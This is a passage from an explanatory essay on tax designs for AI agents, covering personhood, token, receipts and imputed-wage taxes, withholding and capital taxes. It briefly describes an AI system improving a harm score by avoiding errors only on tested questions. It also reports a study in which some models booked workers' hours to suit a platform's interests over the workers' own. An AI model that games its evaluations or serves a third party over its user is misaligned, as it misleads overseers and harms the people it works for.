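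In an interview with Michigan Law, Avi-Yonah describes a version in which the AI system has its own bank account and an instruction to maximise the balance by all lawful means. The system would have an incentive to reduce harm, because a better score would mean less tax. But it would have the same incentive to improve its score without reducing harm, for example by avoiding errors only on the kinds of questions the index tests. If the owner can empty the account, the money is the owner's under existing law, whatever name is on the account, and if nobody can, it is unclear why a company would pay to run the system.

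Avi-Yonah himself worries most about who would set the scores. He thinks setting them would give the IRS too much power and would prefer that an outside agency do it.

### Whether personhood is worth the trouble

Dimitropoulou's *Robot Taxation* (2024) asks whether a robot could be a separate taxpayer, like an individual or a company. She treats robots as capital and concludes that governments should consider a broader reform of business taxation instead of a special tax on robots. Avi-Yonah and colleagues report two of her objections to personhood. First, the administrative burden of creating a person just for tax would outweigh the benefit of separating the AI's income from its owner's. Second, treating AI as a person under tax treaties would repeat the largely residence-based rules that already make this income hard to tax.

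Making each AI system a taxpayer could create a heavy administrative burden. Chand and colleagues imagine a company whose self-driving car spends half its time carrying paying customers and half carrying the company's managers. If the car is a taxpayer, somebody has to decide what the managers' trips are worth, which costs the car can deduct and where it is resident for tax purposes. Ten million such cars would mean ten million new taxpayers. Software agents are even harder to count, because a user can start a hundred copies in a few minutes and delete them the next day.

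If each copy of an AI agent had its own tax-free allowance, Ana could divide her $70,000 profit among five copies. Each would earn $14,000, less than the $16,100 standard deduction, and none would owe income tax. The Supreme Court refused to allow this kind of income splitting in *Lucas v. Earl*. To prevent it, an AI tax would need to apply from the first dollar or treat all of an owner's agents as one taxpayer.

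Avi-Yonah and colleagues answer that personhood would reduce the administrative work, because existing rules for legal persons would apply to AI by default, so legislators would not have to write new ones piece by piece. That seems optimistic because, as Chand and colleagues point out, companies depend on a large body of law about how they begin, keep accounts and hold meetings, and AI systems have nothing similar.

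The reply to Dimitropoulou's second objection is better, since a tax based on users does not depend on where the AI system is resident. But such a tax does not need AI personhood either. India's significant economic presence test and the UN's Article 12B both apply to ordinary companies, based on where their customers are. Giving the tax a new name would not necessarily take it outside the treaties, because the OECD model also covers later taxes that are substantially similar to those it lists, and a tax on a shell's profit looks a lot like a corporate tax.

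Brookings' *Navigating the future of work* asks why robots need legal personality when governments can tax other equipment without it, and answers that the autonomy of these systems calls for clearer and fairer rules. For most of them, though, taxing the shell would be enough. The shell is already a legal entity that can be charged income tax, and Congress could set a higher rate if its AI system had a bad harm score. Legal personality would be useful mainly for a system like Emil's, which has no company to tax.

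### Shielding the people responsible

Another objection is that an AI person could take the blame for what humans have done. Ehrett (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, a report for the Institute for Family Studies, that personhood would make it harder to hold AI companies liable. He also doubts that a chatbot is a distinct entity that could be responsible, since it is only an interface to a model that runs across many data centres.

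The plan by Avi-Yonah and colleagues is open to this objection because it rewards the owner for using a shell. After the $90 licence fee, the 40% AI tax and ordinary corporate tax, the shell in the example has less than $5 left. If the system defamed someone who then won $50 in damages from the shell, that person could not collect most of it. The tax would not help the victim, because it goes to the government.

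They could fairly reply that companies can already put a risky business in a subsidiary, and that they intend the tax to supplement lawsuits, not replace them. A victim might still sue the parent for designing the system carelessly. But if the law is going to encourage shells, it should at least require them to hold insurance or enough capital to pay likely claims, which the proposal does not do.

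Some American states have ruled out AI personhood in advance. Idaho denied it by law in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from its general definition of "person" in 2023, and Utah barred its government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person in 2024. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in late 2025, would go further by preventing AI systems from owning property or managing companies and generally making the owner or user responsible for any harm. The bill had not become law when Ehrett reviewed it in April 2026. He supports its aims but warns that its definition of AI is broad enough to include calculators.

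These laws would not stop Congress from making an AI system a federal taxpayer, because federal law decides who owes federal tax. But they could make the tax hard to collect. State law largely determines who can own property and make contracts, so an AI system might owe federal tax in a state where it could not legally own the money to pay it.

### Harpaz's alternatives

Assaf Harpaz concluded in 2025 that AI models fall outside the income tax, and has since moved from asking who the taxpayer is to asking which taxes to change. His March 2026 abstract, in TaxProf Blog's *Harpaz: Taxing AI*, does not mention AI personhood. He proposes higher capital gains rates for people who sell ownership interests in AI-intensive firms, and a broad consumption tax in the long term if labour's share of income falls.

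Neither tax requires a new kind of legal person. The first would apply to shareholders, whom the tax system can already identify, though legislators would have to define an "AI-intensive" firm. That tax would not affect Emil's agent or Ana, who has no shares to sell.

A consumption tax could apply to what Emil's agent spends without making the agent a taxpayer. If Congress enacted a value added tax like Europe's, the hosting firm and the model provider would add the tax to their bills. A business registered for the tax could claim it back, but an unowned agent could not register. A 10% tax on the $40,000 that Emil's agent spends each year would come to $4,000, almost as much as the $4,200 of income tax that a company with the same profit would owe.

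## Proposals to tax the automated activity

Unlike an income tax, which requires a person with income, an excise tax requires only an event and a business that takes part in it. A fuel supplier, for example, owes tax on each gallon it sells, regardless of who uses it. Some lawmakers and researchers would tax AI in a similar way, based on the text a model processes, the revenue it brings in, the human work it replaces or the payments it receives. The government could collect such a tax on the activity of Emil's agent without having to find Emil.

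Few of these proposals are about unowned agents, however. Most aim to replace tax revenue that governments may lose when software does work people used to do. In *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, a November brief from the research organisation RAND, Wenger (2026) writes that taxes on labour provide about two thirds of US federal revenue. Wenger estimates that over the next 15 years AI could displace 10 to 15% of the hours Americans work, with lawyers, software developers and other highly paid workers affected most.

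How much revenue the government would lose depends on whether displaced workers find other jobs and whether AI companies can charge monopoly prices, the two factors RAND combines in its four scenarios. The technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) thinks the fear of lost revenue is overstated because it expects most displaced workers to move into new occupations, as workers did in earlier waves of technology. If they do, the government will not need a new tax to replace payroll taxes.

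### Four designs

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), an October survey from Vanderbilt University, lists taxes on targets ranging from chips and data centres to layoffs. Brookings published a guide the same month, *Taxing artificial intelligence* (Patel and Mathur, 2026). The four designs below come closest to taxing what an AI agent does.

| Design | Tax base | Who is liable | Who collects | Who probably bears the cost | How to avoid it |
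|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token tax | Text a model processes, or its price | Model provider | Model provider, through its bills | Deployers and users | Run a model privately or buy from abroad |
| Receipts tax | Revenue from AI or robot services | Business that sells the service | The seller, through its tax return | Customers and the seller's owners | Describe the service as human work |
| Imputed wage | Pay a human would have earned | Business that uses the system | That business, through its payroll return | Its owners, customers and remaining staff | Start a business that never had staff |
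| Collection at payment | Money the agent receives | The agent's owner, or a platform if the law says so | Wallet company or platform | The agent's owner and customers | Use a private wallet |

### A tax on tokens

A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of one. Model providers count the tokens their models take in and produce, because they bill many customers by the token. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, argues in The American Prospect that this makes a token tax practical.

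Casar and two colleagues announced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act on August 6, according to MLex's *US House Democrats introduce bill to tax AI companies, offset layoffs* (2026). The bill would tax large AI companies and use the money to create jobs. In an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*, Casar said the tax would be calculated on both a company's tokens and its AI revenue. The company would pay the higher amount, so it could not avoid the tax by manipulating one measure. Fortune (2026) gives the starting rates as 2% and 3%, which would rise once unemployment passed 5%.

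The bill's official congressional record shows that it went to two House committees. It does not appear to have advanced since, and it will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Token taxes have support elsewhere too. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, urge researchers to prioritize a surcharge on model use at the point of sale. The Oxford professor Ben Ansell has proposed an international token tax (The National, 2026).

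A 3% token tax would add $360 to Ana's $12,000 model bill if the provider passed it all on, and she could deduct the extra $360. Ben's company would have to pay the extra cost even in a year when it lost money. So would a business like Mona's café in Stockholm, where the model bill often matched or exceeded the takings.

The tax would also apply to Emil's agent. If $25,000 of its $40,000 in annual costs is for model use, a 3% tax adds $750. The provider would send this to the government without needing to know whose agent it is. But the agent could download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained file, and run it on its rented server. It would then buy no tokens. The cloud computing tax on Ramzanali's list would apply to the hosting bill instead, but it would also apply to the hosting bills of businesses that use no AI.

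Another problem with a fixed charge per token is that it would grow relative to the price as tokens got cheaper. According to The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, token prices have recently fallen roughly 200-fold a year. A charge of $1 per million tokens is 10% of a price of $10. If that price fell 200-fold, to five cents, the charge would be twenty times the price. A percentage tax would avoid this, but its revenue would fall with prices unless people used far more tokens.

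A token is also not a standard unit. Different models divide the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, so a provider could redesign its system to use fewer, longer tokens to lower its tax. Casar's second measure, revenue, limits the benefit of doing so.

### Charging the same tax twice

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026) accept a token tax for now only on what people use for themselves (final consumption). In an illustration excerpted on TaxProf Blog, the tax applies to someone who uses ChatGPT to write a love letter but not to someone who uses it to build an advertising campaign.

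One argument against taxing automated activity relies on a 1971 result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, known as production efficiency. A tax on a business input encourages companies to use a more expensive method that escapes the tax. The economy then produces less from the same resources, and the government has less to tax. It is usually better to let businesses choose the cheapest method and tax what consumers buy.

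A tax on inputs can also fall on the same value more than once. For example, a model provider sells $100 of tokens to a deployer, whose agent adds $100 of value and sells the result to a consumer as another metered AI service. A token tax of 10% of the price applies to both sales, so the first $100 of value is taxed twice.

| | Tax on both sales | Tax on the final sale only |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's price before tax | $100 | $100 |
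| Tax on the first sale | $10 | $0 |
| Deployer's price before tax | $210 | $200 |
| Tax on the second sale | $21 | $20 |
| Consumer pays | $231 | $220 |
| Total tax | $31 | $20 |

The extra $11 is the $10 charged on the first sale plus $1 of tax on that tax. A company that owned both the model and the agent would make only one sale and owe $20, so the tax favours large companies that do everything themselves. If a third business bought the result, added another $100 of value and sold it on, the total tax would be $64.10 instead of $30. Agents that hire other agents could easily create longer chains of sales.

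A value added tax solves this by letting the deployer reclaim the $10 in tax it paid to the provider. Exempting business customers would also work, but someone would have to decide which use counts as business. For example, Ana should pay the tax on the personal part of her model bill, but she has an incentive to claim that all of it was for clients.

With that exemption, a token tax would raise little revenue from Cases 1 to 3, because almost everything those agents do is business. The tax might still apply to Emil's agent, which could not register as a business customer.

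Casar wants the tax to fall on businesses, since one of its purposes is to slow job losses. Korinek and Lockwood's paper gives that aim some support, citing work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. That work shows that, when redistribution is costly, taxing technology that replaces workers can be worth the lost output because it steers companies towards tools that help workers. Such a tax stops working once human labour has lost most of its value. Business use should therefore be exempt if the tax is meant only to raise money, but must be taxed if the aim is to slow automation.

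### A tax on AI or robot receipts

Ramzanali's list includes an AI revenue tax and a robot gross receipts tax. Their main attraction is that they would apply to companies with large sales but no taxable profit. According to Ramzanali, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable.

Like a digital services tax, this tax has the weakness of ignoring costs. A 2% tax on Ana's $100,000 would be $2,000, or about 3% of her profit.

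The seller also has to decide which receipts come from AI. Ana's agent makes almost the whole logo, but another designer might use AI only to suggest colours. If the tax applied whenever software did more than half the work, both designers would have to measure the software's share, which neither of them records. A seller could also have a person spend ten minutes on each logo as an excuse to call the service human work.

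In Case 2, a receipts tax would make the choice of seller matter more. On a $100 sale, the three parties' combined gross receipts range from $140 if the user is the seller to $190 if the model provider is. If all of this counted as AI revenue, a 2% tax would range from $2.80 to $3.80. The parties would therefore have a reason to name the user as the seller, even if the deployer ran the business.

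Ben's LLC is easier to tax because federal law already treats a disregarded entity as separate from its owner for many excise taxes, so the LLC itself would probably be liable. Emil's agent sells its own services without such an entity, and no person exists to file the return, so this design fails unless the law requires the agent's customers or a marketplace to pay instead.

### Charging a wage for software

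In 2017 Bill Gates noted that a factory worker who does $50,000 of work pays income tax and social security tax, and suggested taxing a robot that does the same job "at the same level" (quoted in the 2026 blog post *Reforming the Fiscal Architecture for an Automated World*). One way to apply the idea is to charge the business that uses the machine payroll tax on the estimated wage a human would have earned.

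Ana's agent sells 500 logos a year. If a human designer would need four hours for each and earn $25 an hour, the imputed wage is $50,000, and the tax at the combined American payroll rate of 15.3% would be $7,650. If a faster designer would need only two hours, the imputed wage falls to $25,000 and the tax to $3,825. Ana paid neither wage, and she might never have sold 500 logos at human speed.

Ana also owes $9,891 of self-employment tax on the profit her agent earned. Adding $7,650 would tax much of the same work twice for social security, so she would need a credit for one of the taxes. The idea fits Case 3 better if Ben's company has elected to be taxed as a corporation, because a corporation with no staff pays no payroll tax and its shareholder owes no self-employment tax on its profit.

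For a service with thousands of customers, like the translator in Case 2, it is unclear whether the deployer or each customer "uses" the system. An unowned agent has no employer to charge. If the customers were liable, each would have to estimate the wage for a job that may have cost fifty cents.

Ramzanali's list also includes a tax on layoffs, which are easier to observe than hypothetical wages. But it would miss businesses that use agents from their first day. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that South Korea's policy, often called the first robot tax, concerned a tax credit for investment in automation. Adjusting a credit is much simpler because the business already must report its spending.

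### Collecting tax when the agent is paid

A wallet or payment platform could set aside tax as soon as money arrived. Sovereign OS Labs' *Protocol-Level Taxation for Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a working prototype by a company that builds software for agents. When a customer pays an agent in stablecoins, the software classifies the payment, for example as income or as money the owner put in. If the owner has turned on withholding, the software sends a chosen percentage to a separate tax wallet and the rest to the agent.

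The tax wallet belongs to the owner, who also chooses the percentage and declares the country. Sovereign OS Labs acknowledges that no tax authority recognises the system. The system is therefore closer to a savings plan for a future tax bill than to tax collection. It could still help Ana, who might otherwise let her agent spend the money.

The right percentage is hard to choose because income tax depends on profit. Withholding 15% of Ana's $100,000 would set aside $15,000, slightly more than her $14,343 bill. If her costs doubled to $60,000, she would owe only about $7,430, but the software would still set aside $15,000. In a compulsory system, she would have to claim the difference back. Ben could do the same for his LLC. In Case 2, the wallet would need a way to distinguish a deployer who was the seller from one who was only passing money on to a user.

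To tax an unowned agent, the law would have to make the platform withhold the tax and send it to the government. A 5% charge on the $60,000 that Emil's agent receives each year would raise $3,000. The charge would have to be a final tax, because nobody could claim a refund for the agent's costs.

Such a charge would work only while the agent's customers paid through a company that the law could reach, but Emil's agent controls its own wallet and can ask customers to pay it directly. A stablecoin issuer might be able to add a charge to every transfer, but it could not easily distinguish a customer's payment from Ana moving savings between two of her own wallets.

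### Taxing what the agent saves

A token tax applies only to what Emil's agent spends, not to the $20,000 it saves each year. Korinek and Lockwood propose a different tax for a future in which autonomous AI systems produce most of the economy's value and keep much of it. In *The future of tax policy* (2026), their shorter account for Brookings, they imagine an AI system that operates as an independent company and reinvests most of its earnings. Because such a system might show little taxable profit, they would tax its accumulation of resources directly.

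Setting the tax resembles deciding how much timber to cut from a growing forest. Taxing more now lets people consume more today but leaves less capital to grow. In the simplest version of the model, the best annual tax on the AI system's capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4%. Under other assumptions, including a 20% return on capital, the best tax is about 11%.

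These rates would produce a tax of $2,400 or $6,600 a year on the $60,000 in the agent's wallet. This is only an illustration, because the model describes an entire economy and not one small wallet. The model also does not provide a way to access the wallet, so the government would still need someone like the stablecoin issuer to take the money.

### Splitting the value of a task

*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing the full value of each task among human labour, AI, robots, data and ordinary capital. Every large enough agent or robot would have a digital record naming its legal owner, who would pay tax on the shares produced by AI and robots. The software would not become a legal person.

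In their invented example, a delivery company replaces 70 of its 100 workers with 40 AI agents and 50 delivery robots. It produces $1 million of net value in a month:

1. The system attributes 25% of the value to AI and 30% to robots, a total of $550,000.
2. The company subtracts $50,000 for computing, electricity and maintenance, which leaves $500,000.
3. The tax rate starts at 12%. It rises by 5.6 percentage points because of the lost jobs, and falls by 3 points for retraining workers and 2 points for safer deliveries.
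4. The final rate is 12.6%, so the company owes $63,000.

Of this, $25,200 would reduce payroll taxes for the remaining workers, and $37,800 would go into a public investment fund.

The first step, dividing the value between the person and the agent, is the hardest. One proposed method is the Shapley value, which averages what each contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could join. For example, suppose Ana and her agent make a $200 logo together, and alone the agent could have made a $120 logo and Ana a $60 one. The agent adds $120 if it comes first and $140 if it comes second, so its share is the average, $130, and Ana's is $70. But nobody can tell from the finished logo what Ana could have made alone. If she convinces the tax authority that she could have made a $160 logo, the agent's share falls to $80.

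Syed and colleagues recognise that the shares would be approximate and that companies might disguise job cuts as help for workers or send false data. They describe the results of their policy simulation only in general terms, so it is hard to judge how well the system would work. In Case 2, the parties would at least have to name an owner in the digital records. For Ben's company, the records would mostly add paperwork. The scheme would not resolve the case of Emil's agent, because it charges the tax to whoever the record names as owner.

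### When an agent decides how much a person works

Taxes also change how much people work, and governments usually judge the effect from income data. This is harder when an AI agent decides how much a person works. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) studies workers whose agents choose or recommend their hours.

In the standard theory, workers choose their own hours and stop when another hour's pay is just worth the effort. If a slightly higher tax makes them work a little less, their welfare barely changes, because they were almost indifferent to that last hour. An agent that chooses a worker's hours might stop at a different point. For example, two couriers' agents might each book a final hour that pays $20 after tax, when the first courier would need $30 to make the effort worthwhile and the second only $10. If a tax increase makes both agents drop that hour, the first courier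 is $10 better off and the second $10 worse off, but the tax authority sees the same fall in income for both.

Zhang and colleagues add this effect to the usual formula for the best marginal tax rate:

rate = (*A* − *B* × *χ*) ÷ (*A* + *B*)

Here *A* is the social gain from moving money away from people above a given income, *B* measures how strongly income responds to tax, and *χ* is the benefit to workers of earning slightly more, weighted towards those who respond most. If *A* is 0.4 and *B* is 0.6, the best rate is 40% when agents choose exactly what workers want. It is 52% if agents book too much work, making *χ* −0.2, and 28% if they book too little, making *χ* 0.2. Income data alone cannot show which case applies.

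To test whether real AI models behave differently from one another, the researchers ran 4,500 tests on five of them, using five wage levels, three tax rates and three randomness settings. In each test, the model chose from 27 options for weekly working hours, ranging from 5 to 70. It was shown the income, fatigue, unmet financial need and overall score for each option.

The model picked the highest score in 899 of 900 runs when told to do so, either for itself or as a worker's assistant. Results varied widely when the instructions added a platform's interest in getting more work done, in either a mild or an aggressive form.

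| Engine | More hours than the best score | Fewer hours | Best score | Average change in weekly hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 9 | 0 | 711 | +0.03 |
| DeepSeek | 21 | 15 | 684 | −0.07 |
| GLM | 20 | 65 | 635 | −0.70 |
| GPT-mini | 196 | 11 | 513 | +1.54 |
| Qwen | 132 | 92 | 496 | +0.15 |

Qwen's average was close to zero, but it departed from the best score in 31% of these runs. GPT-mini's and Qwen's increases were concentrated at the two lowest wage levels, while most of GLM's cuts were at the highest. The effect of tax had no consistent direction across the engines.

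The recommendations were made in a designed laboratory, where no worker followed them and the researchers wrote the scores. Real platforms might give different instructions. The tests show that engines can respond differently to the same conflict, but they do not measure anyone's welfare or establish what tax rate a government should set. To study those questions, Zhang and colleagues would combine tax records with logs of what agents recommended and what workers overrode, and with surveys of how many hours people want to work.

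The finding is a reason for caution about taxes meant to discourage automated activity, because in Cases 1 to 3 a fall in an agent's earnings could mean that its owner has lost useful income or has escaped unwanted work. This ambiguity does not arise for Emil's agent, which has no user whose welfare its choices could serve.

### The case against a special tax

Opponents often start by objecting that what would be taxed is hard to define. "What counts as one robot?" asked Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). Taxing something physical, such as a data centre's electricity, does not entirely avoid the problem. Faivre and Cen note that this electricity is easy to measure, but that the part used for AI is much harder to separate. A search engine, for example, also produces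 data that companies later use to train models.

Another objection is that the tax would discourage investment. Korinek and Lockwood compare a tax on computing power to a tax on steel during the industrial revolution, and Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* repeats the comparison. Korinek has an unpaid advisory role at Anthropic, which had no input into the analysis. The objection is strong against taxes on chips and robots, but much weaker against a token tax that applies only to consumers. One reason to consider a compute tax, according to the economist Simon Johnson, is that it would slow automation (quoted in Cato Institute, 2026).

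If only American providers owed a token tax, customers could also avoid it by switching to foreign providers. The government could make business customers pay the tax on imported AI services, as many countries do with value added tax, but an unowned agent would not file the required return. Ansell's international tax would cover more of this activity if enough countries joined.

The strongest objection to these taxes in Cases 1 to 3 is that the owners already owe tax on their profits. Ana owes $14,343 a year, and a new tax on her agent would not clarify whose income the $100,000 is. If lawmakers think owners pay too little, they can raise the rates on profits, dividends and capital gains without defining AI. Gordon and Patel argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that how the law taxes income from capital matters more than whether it taxes AI. The Tax Foundation would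 rely on general consumption taxes.

General taxes also have gaps. Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI* reports Avi-Yonah's view that raising corporate tax may be the easier way to recover lost revenue, but a company that keeps reinvesting may have no taxable profit. Ramzanali adds that five large technology companies received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, which is a reason to examine those breaks before creating a new tax. Senator Ron Wyden has proposed limiting tax benefits for new data centres and adding an excise tax. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, S. 4825, would instead impose a one-time tax on large AI companies based on their stock, regardless of profit. RAND's *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026) suggests considering special taxes if a few AI companies make windfall profits.

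None of the federal proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026, but Faivre and Cen report that Virginia lawmakers approved what seems to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. If Emil's agent ran in Virginia, its hosting bill would cover a tiny part of such a tax.

The unowned agent is the best argument for taxing an event, but a special AI tax is not necessary, because a general value added tax would also reach what the agent spends. That tax would not reach the $60,000 in the agent's wallet until the agent spent it.
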